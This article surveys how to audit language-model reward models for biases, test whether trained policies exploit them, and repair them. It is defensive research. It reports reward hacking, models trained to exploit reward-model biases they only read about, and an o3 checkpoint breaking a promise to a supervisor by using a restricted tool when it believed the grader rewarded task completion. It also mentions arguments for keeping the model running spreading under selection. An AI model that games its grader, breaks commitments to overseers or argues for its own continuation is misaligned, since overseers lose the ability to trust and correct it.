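The kind of text requested explains only part of this pattern. A penalty makes sense for Python code (−2.20), which extra spaces can break, but workplace emails (−3.68) and dream interpretations (−0.67) are plain text and also lost reward. Spacing may also raise the reward for responses that decline or hedge. The largest gains came from conspiracy theories (+2.37), the model's consciousness, suspicious-looking requests and political opinions, all of which invite disclaimers. Two of the three political responses that Wang and colleagues print avoid giving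 an opinion. However, requests for help with unethical behaviour must also draw many refusals, and they gained only 0.59. Splitting the responses on each topic by whether they answer the question would test the idea without new edits.

### Two biases that depend on one rewriter

Two of the 10 are weaker than their ticks in the results table suggest: the encouragement to gather evidence (B13 in Wang and colleagues' numbering) and the description of mistakes that lead to discovery (B15).

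| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| B13, change in reward | +1.73 ± 0.31 | +2.08 ± 0.40 | −0.17 ± 0.31 |
| B13, judge win rate | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| B15, change in reward | +1.87 ± 0.65 | +1.57 ± 0.71 | +0.12 ± 0.46 |
| B15, judge win rate | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

The reward model scores responses higher when GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku adds either attribute, while the judge prefers responses without them when GPT-5-mini or Grok makes the edits. Each evaluator therefore meets the two-out-of-three rule, but only on GPT-5-mini's edits do they disagree in the way that defines a bias. On Claude Haiku's edits, the judge slightly prefers the responses that the reward model scores higher.

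This happens because Wang and colleagues apply the partial conjunction test to the reward model and the judge separately. A standard way to test a claim that requires two things at once is the intersection–union test, described by Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016) in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*. It accepts the claim only if every part is significant, so the larger p-value determines the result. *CLIMB*, a paper on genomic data, similarly adapts the partial conjunction test to count only results that fit a specified pattern.

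An auditor can combine the two ideas by taking the larger of the two p-values for each rewriter and then doubling the second-smallest of the three. For B13, the larger p-values are close to 0 for GPT-5-mini, about 0.86 for Grok and about 0.95 for Claude Haiku. The second-smallest is 0.86, so B13 clearly fails. B15 also fails, with a second-smallest value of about 0.3. The other eight still pass, so eight is a better count of confirmed biases than ten.

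A stricter rule would require both effects from all three rewriters. Tran and Leung (2025), in *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies*, call this the most appealing standard for a general finding but also the one most likely to miss real effects. Based on the published figures, six candidates would probably pass: triple spaces, invented quotations, explanations in brackets, claims of continuous learning, the political disclaimer and the suggestion to see a professional. The reporting checklist would fail because Grok's edits raised the reward by only 0.58 ± 0.76, although the judge disliked the checklist whichever model wrote it.

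B13 and B15 may still be real biases in some form. In the printed examples, B15 clearly looks like a fault. One user asks how to get into a cinema without paying, and the edited refusal mentions that people give themselves away by acting nervous near the ticket takers, which is useful advice for someone who wants to sneak in. Claude Haiku may have written milder versions that the judge had no reason to reject. The judge may also have favoured text from its own model family, since Claude Haiku's edits had the highest win rate of the three rewriters for 11 of the 17 candidates. Reading the pairs from each rewriter side by side would be the quickest way to find out.

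### When people disagree about the fault

The suggestion to see a mental health professional passed every test and had one of the largest effects in the audit, but that doesn't necessarily mean it makes a response worse.

The advice is conditional, suggesting that the user might consider speaking to someone if the topic is causing distress. One printed example is a reply to a user who believes that Tupac Shakur faked his death and is hiding in Cuba. Nothing in the user's message suggests distress, and the advice could seem to hint that the user is ill. But some people who write to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory are frightened, and a sentence they can ignore does little harm.

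More expert opinion might not settle it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation between their ratings was only 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this to different views of what a good response should do, and argues that better calibration of the raters would not remove it. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study did not measure how consistent each psychiatrist was.

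Wang and colleagues' manual check is enough to establish that two descriptions mean the same thing, that an edit has garbled a sentence, or that triple spacing is ugly and useless, but not that advice about mental health is unwelcome, because that depends on values and on who is asking. For a candidate like this, an auditor could collect votes from several people and report the split instead of choosing between "bias" and "not a bias".

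The auditor would learn more by varying the prompts. If half of them contain signs of distress and half don't, a good reward model should reward the suggestion much more in the first half. If the reward rises by 3 points in both, the model is rewarding the suggestion whether or not the user needs it. Even people who like the advice in the right place would consider that a fault.

Explanations in brackets raise a milder version of the same problem. One user asks for a short answer on whether the model has any subjective experience, and the edited response says that the model works "without consciousness or self-awareness (subjective experience)". The bracket adds only length here, but a similar explanation could help a beginner who asks a technical question, so the finding is best reported together with the topic of the prompts it came from.

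### Finding the right description

A confirmed description can still be too narrow. Wang and colleagues suspected that the uncited quotation from an official was one case of a wider preference for invented content. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering specific false details about the event that were not obviously wrong. They told the rewriters to keep the length and style the same and not to turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

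The added details raised the reward by 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotation had, and the judge again rated them unfavourably. The reward model therefore also favours invented details other than quotations. Wang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models trained on human feedback become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

The result doesn't show whether the reward model favors the quotation because its content is invented or because it looks like a cited source. In one printed pair, the original response says that it can't verify information about a video game. The edited version attributes those words to the game's developer: "we cannot verify information on crossplay in Baldur's Gate 3". The quotation is fabricated, but it adds no new claim about the game. If pairs like this gain as much reward as the others, the reward model may be responding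 to the look of a cited source. An auditor could test the two explanations separately by making four versions of each response, with and without a quotation and with and without invented details.

The result also doesn't show that the reward model prefers falsehood. Every specific detail about an event that never happened is false, so these prompts can't distinguish a preference for false details from a preference for details of any kind. To test this, the auditor would use questions about real events and write a vague answer, an answer with true details and an answer with false details of the same length for each one. If both detailed answers scored 2.5 points above the vague one, the accurate description would be "rewards specific detail and does not check whether it is true". If the false details scored lower than the true ones, the reward model would have some ability to tell them apart.

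The same approach works for broadening any description. The auditor should write the new wording before looking at the results that will test it, and the test should include examples that the old wording does not cover. Testing a rival description that fits the original examples equally well also helps, since almost any broad wording will succeed if the pairs still contain the narrow attribute.

He and colleagues argue, however, that concrete descriptions are more useful than coarse ones such as "length" or "confidence", because they specify the direction of the preference and give a rewriter something definite to change. For example, two rewriters will add "Hope this helps!" in the same way but may disagree about what counts as a false detail. An auditor can report the broad description as an explanation and use the narrow one as a repeatable test.

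### One family of reward models

All these results come from one reward model, and Wang and colleagues studied only its family because of the judge's cost. They did not test whether the 10 findings hold for reward models from other developers.

Some kinds of fault are certainly more widespread. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench, a benchmark built on the observation that current reward models often become much less accurate after small edits that don't change the meaning. One of the edits shortens Python code by renaming variables and removing spaces. *Reward Auditor* (2025), another audit based on statistical tests, adds extra spaces around punctuation, among other changes, but in the user's prompt and not in the response. Others have therefore tested for sensitivity to spacing, though this doesn't mean that another reward model would *prefer* triple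 spaces.

A specific preference in one reward model may not appear in others. In *Alignment Tampering*, one reward model favoured responses containing the word "AI", but four others, including one from Skywork, gave such responses lower average scores than the versions without the word.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four built on Qwen3 and four on Llama, and argues that good preference data matter more than the strength of the base model. As a next step, an auditor could score the existing test pairs with the other seven models, without any new rewriting or judging. The eight presumably learned from much of the same data, so a preference that appears in all of them probably comes from the data, while one that appears only in the Llama versions more likely comes from the base model.

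## Finding out whether training exploits a bias

An audit can confirm that a reward model prefers an attribute, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained on that reward model will learn the attribute. Wang and colleagues think biases are worth finding even if a policy may never learn some of them, because it is hard to predict which ones it will learn.

### When a policy picks up an attribute

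Three conditions have to hold:

- The policy sometimes produces the attribute. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a policy already writes, so it can't reward something that never appears.
- Responses with the attribute score higher overall, after allowing for everything else that usually comes with it.
- The gain is large enough compared with β, the price of moving away from the reference model.

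Suppose the attribute adds ΔR to every response and has no other connection with the reward. Since the ideal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), adding up the responses with and without the attribute gives

new odds = old odds × exp(ΔR/β),

where the odds are p / (1 − p) for an attribute that appears in a share p of responses. Triple spacing raised the reward by about 1.2 points on political questions. With β = 0.5, its odds would grow by a factor of exp(2.4), or about 11. With β = 0.1, the factor would be about 163,000.

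| Starting rate | Ideal rate, β = 0.5 | Ideal rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 in 1,000,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 94% |
| 1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 55% | over 99.9% |

With the larger β, an attribute that starts in 10% of responses ends up in most of them, while one that starts in 1 in 10,000 stays so rare that few users would ever see it.

A real run may fall well short of these figures when the attribute is rare. A run of 200 steps with 128 responses each produces 25,600 responses, so an attribute with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear two or three times. In the simplest kind of policy training, the attribute's log odds grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)ΔR, so growth is initially about 900 times slower when the attribute starts at 1 in 10,000 than when it starts at 10%. Triple spacing never appeared in the responses Wang and colleagues sampled,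 so an ordinary short run would probably not produce it.

The formula also assumes that the attribute is unrelated to everything else in the response. Without that assumption, the factor is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses with the attribute, divided by the same average over those without it. Suppose an attribute adds 1 point, but the policy mostly uses it in responses that are otherwise 3 points worse. Responses with the attribute then score 2 points lower on average, and early training will tend to make them rarer even though R(A) is positive.

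### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). They compare a true reward, which expresses what the developers want, with a proxy that the developers use for training. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They proved that when every policy is possible, any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable, unless one gives every policy the same score. A learned reward model will therefore almost always be hackable in principle. Wang, Tian and colleagues add that reward hacking in language models rarely looks like a collapse, because the policy learns to look good to the evaluator.

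In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the failure develops. They used a large reward model to supply the gold reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell with further optimisation, which is called overoptimisation.

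One of their methods was best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

gain = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 point when d is 2 and return to zero when d is 4. Later work has found ways to delay the decline by retraining the reward model on its own failures.

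However, a single attribute can spread without showing up in a curve of overall quality. In one experiment in *Alignment Tampering*, training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of responses containing the word "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. The judge's win rate for the trained policy against its starting version also rose, because the responses were becoming more helpful and safer. This may not count as hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but few developers would want a chatbot that mentions AI in every answer.

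### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward error that reached users. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked the investigators to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

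The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

The personality's instructions called for playful language, which could explain some of this. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

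These were not matched pairs, so the outputs with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful, which is what the reward was for. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself raised the score. The case that the reward signal encouraged goblins is still strong, because mentions also rose during training under the Nerdy prompt.

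The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI suggests that reusing outputs can spread a tic further. In this explanation, training rewards some playful responses that contain the tic, so the policy produces it more often. Developers then use some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

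OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

People noticed this fault in deployed models, and months passed before anyone traced it to a reward. An audit of the reward signal might have found the preference earlier, but might not have classed it as a bias. As OpenAI says, a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, so a judge comparing two responses might well choose the one with the goblin. The fault is the repetition across conversations, which the judge can't see in a single pair. An auditor could test for this kind of fault by having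 the judge compare two batches of ten responses, one in which every response has the attribute and one in which none does.

### When matched pairs show no preference

An attribute can also spread when the reward model does not favour it. *Alignment Tampering* shows this with a purpose-built policy, Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you". One kind was accurate, safe and full of the word "AI", while the other was unhelpful or harmful and did not contain the word.

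They then used four public reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, to select the best of up to 16 responses from this policy. With every reward model, the selected responses contained "AI" more often as the number of responses to choose from grew. Yet these same four models gave lower scores to responses containing the word in matched pairs. The table compares the word's average effect in those pairs with the average gap between the policy's own responses.

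| Reward model | Effect of "AI" in matched pairs | Policy's own responses, with "AI" minus without |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| URM | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | −0.36 | +1.02 |
| SARM | −0.03 | +0.09 |

The responses containing "AI" were better, so the reward models were right to prefer them, and the word spread as a result. When the researchers made responses with and without "AI" about equally good, selection no longer increased the share containing the word. When the responses with "AI" were only slightly better, selecting from 16 responses still raised that share from 11.0% to 33.2%. More harmful attributes spread in the same way, including promotion of Tesla, praise of militarism, and arguments for keeping the model running.

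This shows a limit of audits that use counterfactual pairs. R(A) measures whether the attribute itself earns reward, but training acts on whole responses, including whatever normally accompanies the attribute. To predict the effect of training, an auditor therefore also needs to compare the policy's own unedited responses that have the attribute with those that don't.

| | Policy's responses with the attribute score higher | Policy's responses with the attribute score lower |
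|---|---|---|
| R(A) above 0 | Likely to spread, so repair the reward model | May stay rare until the policy uses it in better responses |
| R(A) at or below 0 | May spread along with something better, so change the policy's starting data | Unlikely to spread |

The experiment was artificial, and the researchers leave open whether ordinary training produces such a policy. They also tested the four public reward models only with best-of-n selection, which can only choose among the responses it is given. Reinforcement learning might eventually produce good responses without "AI", and these reward models would score those responses even higher.

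Another experiment in the paper, closer to the situation that worries an auditor, showed that a biased reward model can pass its bias to an ordinary policy. The researchers used PPO to train two ordinary policies, in which "AI" had no link with quality, against reward models that had learned from the tampered preferences. By the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest win rate, the share of responses with "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

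The increases are much smaller than the formula for the ideal policy predicts. The paper lists β = 0.001 for PPO. With that value, even a gain of 0.01 points would multiply the odds by about 22,000, which would raise a rate of 10% to above 99.9%. The formula therefore predicts the results of a short run poorly, especially when β is tiny.

### Policies that exploit biases they have only read about

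In these cases, the policy learned an attribute because training rewarded examples of it. In 2025, Anthropic tested another way for a policy to learn an attribute. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 reward model biases and trained a language model on synthetic documents that described them as real. According to these documents, reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, favour an unidiomatic style of variable name in Python, and penalise advice to see a doctor.

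Reading the documents alone did not make the model exploit the biases. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. They left out fine-tuning examples where any of the other five could have applied, but the model began to exploit those five as well.

The model also exploited biases it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer responses with code blocks, even where the blocks serve no purpose. The model then answered a question about a different article, on solar panels, and put part of its answer in a code block. To check that it wasn't simply adopting every preference it read about, the researchers compared this result with its responses to articles about the preferences of other entities. During training, the model increasingly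 favoured the reward models' preferences.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Their model also exploited held-out biases, but a version trained only to imitate high-reward responses generalised less well. Contrasting high-reward with low-reward responses, as DPO does, may therefore teach a model the general pattern better than imitation does.

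Both experiments made the connection unusually easy to learn, since the documents described the biases explicitly and the training rewarded dozens of them. But they show that a starting rate near zero does not fully protect against exploitation. A policy that has learned to do what reward models score highly could start using an attribute without ever being rewarded for it.

### Learning to please the grader

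Ordinary reinforcement learning may produce a weaker version of this tendency. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), and define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is anything that scores the model's output, such as a reward model or an automatic check of its code. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model can learn a narrow hack without considering the grader at all, and a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

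To measure it, they go through these steps:

1. Write synthetic documents which state that the grader rewards one style of code and that another authority, such as the users or the developer, wants the opposite style.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences reversed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

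The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants the style − rate when the other authority wants it.

The second copy is needed because reading about a style might make any model use it more. That effect would appear in both copies, so comparing them would tend to cancel it out. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, since a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

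They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during the run. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little.

A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

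| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents about finishing the task changed little. The documents about honesty had a large effect. This suggests the checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

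To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety laboratory, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap on coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. A toy model in *Physics of RL* offers one possible explanation. In it, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it starts out very rare. A habit such as triple spacing earns reward on some topics and loses it on others, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a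 Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more common.

This evidence is indirect for an audit of a reward model, because the documents in the o3 experiments described the automatic graders used for tasks with checkable answers, not a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Tracking attributes during a short training run

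The most direct way to find out whether a policy will exploit a bias is to train one against the reward model and count how often its outputs show the feature the bias favors. A short run is enough for a first answer.

1. Sample at least 1,000 responses from the starting policy and measure how often each attribute appears. Include the topics where the audit found the bias and some where it did not. A program can count triple spaces and stock phrases, and a language model can detect the rest.
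2. Compare the rewards of the policy's own responses with and without each attribute, prompt by prompt.
3. Apply best-of-n selection and count again. This needs no training, but selecting from 16 responses can raise a rate at most 16-fold, so it reveals little about attributes that hardly ever appear.
4. Train the policy against the target reward model and save checkpoints along the way.
5. Repeat the run with a control reward, which subtracts the measured R(A) whenever the attribute is present. Use at least two random seeds for each reward.
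6. Count every attribute at each checkpoint on new prompts, and have the judge and some people compare the responses with those of the starting policy.

If the attribute spreads under the target reward but not under the control, the policy is probably exploiting the bias. If it spreads equally under both, it is more likely to be correlated with something else that the reward model scores highly, as "AI" was in *Alignment Tampering*.

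An auditor needs about 2,300 responses from each of the two checkpoints to detect a rise in an attribute's frequency from 1% to 2% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold. If an attribute appears in none of 1,000 responses, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

If an attribute is too rare to measure, the auditor can fine-tune the starting policy to produce it more often, for example by using triple spacing in 5% of its responses. Reinforcement learning then has enough examples to raise or lower the rate. If the rate falls towards zero, the bias is probably harmless in that training setup. If it climbs, training had failed to exploit the bias only because the attribute was rare, and a few badly formatted examples in a later dataset could change that.

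The auditor should also count features that were not on the list of biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with correctness, and using at least two starting policies. Their advice is for testing a repaired reward model, but it applies equally well before a repair. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting for deployment.

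In the goblin case, OpenAI suspects a slower route, in which outputs from one model become training examples for the next. A single short run can't reproduce this, but developers can check for it by counting how often the known attributes appear in each new set of fine-tuning data before they train on it.

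## Repairing the reward model and judging how far to trust it

If a policy learns an attribute that makes its responses worse, developers can retrain the reward model on comparisons that contradict the bias. Much of the preparation is already done, because the audit produced a description of the attribute and a rewriter that can add it to a response.

### Adding the attribute to rejected responses

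He and colleagues build repair data from existing comparisons in four steps:

1. Take a comparison in which people preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, and leave y⁺ unchanged.
2. Have GPT-4o make a small edit to y⁻ that adds the attribute but keeps the content. Call the result ỹ⁻.
3. In a separate call, have GPT-4o check that ỹ⁻ has the attribute, that y⁺ lacks it, and that y⁺ is still the better response.
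4. Mix the pairs that pass with an equal number of ordinary comparisons, and fine-tune the reward model on both.

The loss is the usual one, with the altered response in place of the original:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, ỹ⁻) ).

In their question about an updated model's accuracy, the prompt gives an expected figure of about 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs. Suppose people preferred a response that gives both figures to one that gives only the 70%. The rewriter pads the rejected response by repeating the 70% in other words. If the reward model scores the preferred response 2.0, the original rejected response 1.5 and the padded one 3.0, the loss is 0.47 for the original pair and 1.31 for the altered pair.

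The strength of the correction is 1 minus the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. Padding the worse response raises it from 0.38 to 0.73, so training corrects the reward model about twice as strongly on the pair it ranks wrongly because of the bias. The human label is still correct, because padding has not made the worse response any better.

For RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues started with 500 comparisons for each of the six biases they had found. Only 775 passed the checks, about a quarter of the total. They also fine-tuned a copy of each reward model on the same amount of ordinary data, to see how much of any improvement came from extra training alone. The table gives accuracy on two tests of resistance to reward hacking and on JudgeBench, which tests general judging ability.

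| Reward model and test | Original | Ordinary data only | With repair data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| FsfairX, JudgeBench | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBench | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
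| Skywork-V2-1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, JudgeBench | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data accounts for more than half of each gain. The repair data matters more on JudgeBiasBench, where it adds about 5 points for FsfairX and 4 for RM-Mistral-7B beyond what ordinary data achieves. Skywork, initially the strongest of the three, hardly improves on either test. General ability, measured on JudgeBench, falls by 1.3 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork and rises by 1.7 for FsfairX. JudgeBench has only a few hundred comparisons, so chance could explain changes of this size.

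Skywork's accuracy on the sycophancy questions in RewardHackBench fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. Fine-tuning on ordinary data alone lowered all three reward models' scores on these questions by 2 to 5 points, so the data may itself favour agreement with the user. He et al. did not train policies against the repaired reward models, so these results don't show whether the repairs would change what a chatbot writes.

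A repair for length bias can balance length within each training pair instead of adding it to the losing side. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, look for pairs where the reward model prefers a longer response A to a shorter response B but usually switches its choice when they alter only the length. They then rewrite A to B's length, keeping its meaning, and train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer the original A to a version of the same length with worse content. Length then doesn't help predict either label. However, the label for B comes from the reward model's changed choice, not from a person, so it could be wrong if shortening A removed something useful.

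### Retraining on successful attacks

Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by training it on new preference pairs. The rejected response in each pair is a successful attack from their trained attacker. The preferred response is an ordinary one from the starting model that the target reward model scores above average for that prompt. Nobody has to label these pairs, because the attacks are nearly always worse.

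Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, attack it, and repeat. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the trained policy worse, which they attribute to the attacks being too similar to one another.

According to the paper's introduction, policy training can run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appears. In the experiments with real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulated experiments, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better than with an ordinary reward model, so the main benefit is that training stays safe for longer. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

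A developer who already stops training early would gain little from this. It is more useful when nobody can tell exactly when quality starts to fall, which is usually the case without a gold reward.

Pathmanathan and Huang also retrain reward models on failures, which they find by steering responses token by token. They report that this made the models more robust on both their safety data sets without reducing the quality of the rewards or of the policies trained with those rewards.

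### Repair without a list of biases

An audit can only supply repair data for biases it has found. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes CROME, a method that instead starts from the qualities a good response needs. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists these qualities, such as accuracy or conciseness, then rewrites responses to improve or worsen one at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

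A second kind of training pair teaches it to ignore everything else. The researchers take two responses to one question and attach them to an unrelated question. In one example, two summaries of a seventeenth-century play appear as answers to a question about serial-port standards. Neither is any use, so the reward model should score them equally. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss is

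−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ].

The loss is smallest, about 0.69, when Δ is 0, and rises to 1.13 when Δ is 2. If the reward model favours one summary for its length or layout, training reduces that preference without anyone having to identify it.

With the usual Bradley–Terry design, CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, a rival method that uses responses from other prompts, reached 83.5%. The paper's headline gain of 5.3 points over RRM comes from a different kind of model that compares two responses directly.

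The same comparison model was more accurate than RRM under 21 of 23 edits that should not affect which response is better. With extra spaces around punctuation, it was about 8 points more accurate, even though its training did not cover spacing. But with code appended to a response, it was about 31 points less accurate than RRM. On RewardBench 2, it also scored slightly lower than an unrepaired model on mathematics and on following precise instructions. A general repair can evidently create weaknesses as well as remove them, so the repaired model needs an audit too.

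### Changing the score without retraining

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model from the inside. Just before the output layer, the model represents each response as a list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that tracks length, they average h over long correct answers and over short correct answers, subtract the two averages and scale the result to length 1. They call this direction p, and they remove it from every response:

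h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the output layer computes the score as r = w · h, the new score is

r′ = r − α(p · h)(w · p).

Suppose h has only two numbers, one for wordiness and one for quality, with w = (0.5, 1) and p = (1, 0). A wordy answer with h = (3, 4) scores 5.5, and an equally good concise answer with h = (1, 4) scores 4.5. After the correction, both score 4. The method needs few labelled examples, and developers can apply it to a finished reward model.

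It worked for biases that correspond to a fairly simple direction:

- **Length.** In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.
- **Expressions of doubt.** All five models became less inclined to prefer a flat wrong answer to a hedged one. After the correction, they still preferred direct answers on questions they could answer correctly.
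- **Position.** Three of the five became less sensitive to where the correct option appeared in a list.

Fein and colleagues could not reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing some other harm. One reward model favored agreement with the user 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% when the user was wrong. A single correction for agreement would affect both figures, so a good repair has to make the reward model depend more on whether the user is correct.

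A preference for the style of particular language models also looks hard to remove with a single linear correction, which Fein and colleagues expect to fail because style is hard to separate from content. To measure this preference, they computed how much more predictable a response is to one language model than to a panel of others, then correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

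The corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that there was no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points. Five points is roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard, so a developer choosing between leading models might want a stricter limit.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests a related repair, a small added layer that takes the features of a sparse autoencoder as input and adjusts the score. On Skywork-V2-8B, it restored 81% of the correct preferences that stock phrases had reversed, but only 21% of those reversed by paraphrases. A cruder version, which suppresses 200 features, restored 30% of the paraphrased cases but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%.

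### How a repair can go wrong

Overcorrection is the most obvious danger. In He and colleagues' repair pairs, only the rejected response has the attribute. A reward model can therefore reduce its loss by penalizing the attribute everywhere, although the aim was only to stop over-rewarding it. This would do little harm with triple spacing, but penalizing lists would make the model misjudge how-to guides, where readers have good reason to want lists. Developers can guard against this by adding comparisons in which the preferred response has the attribute and needs it.

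A policy trained on an overcorrected reward model can end up worse than one trained on the biased original. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* compares several reward models by training a policy against each. Using ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality, roughly halved the length of the policy's responses. But the policy's win rate fell from 52.4% to 41.5%, on a measure that already adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. The reward models that penalise wordiness after careful data curation may have a milder form of the same problem.

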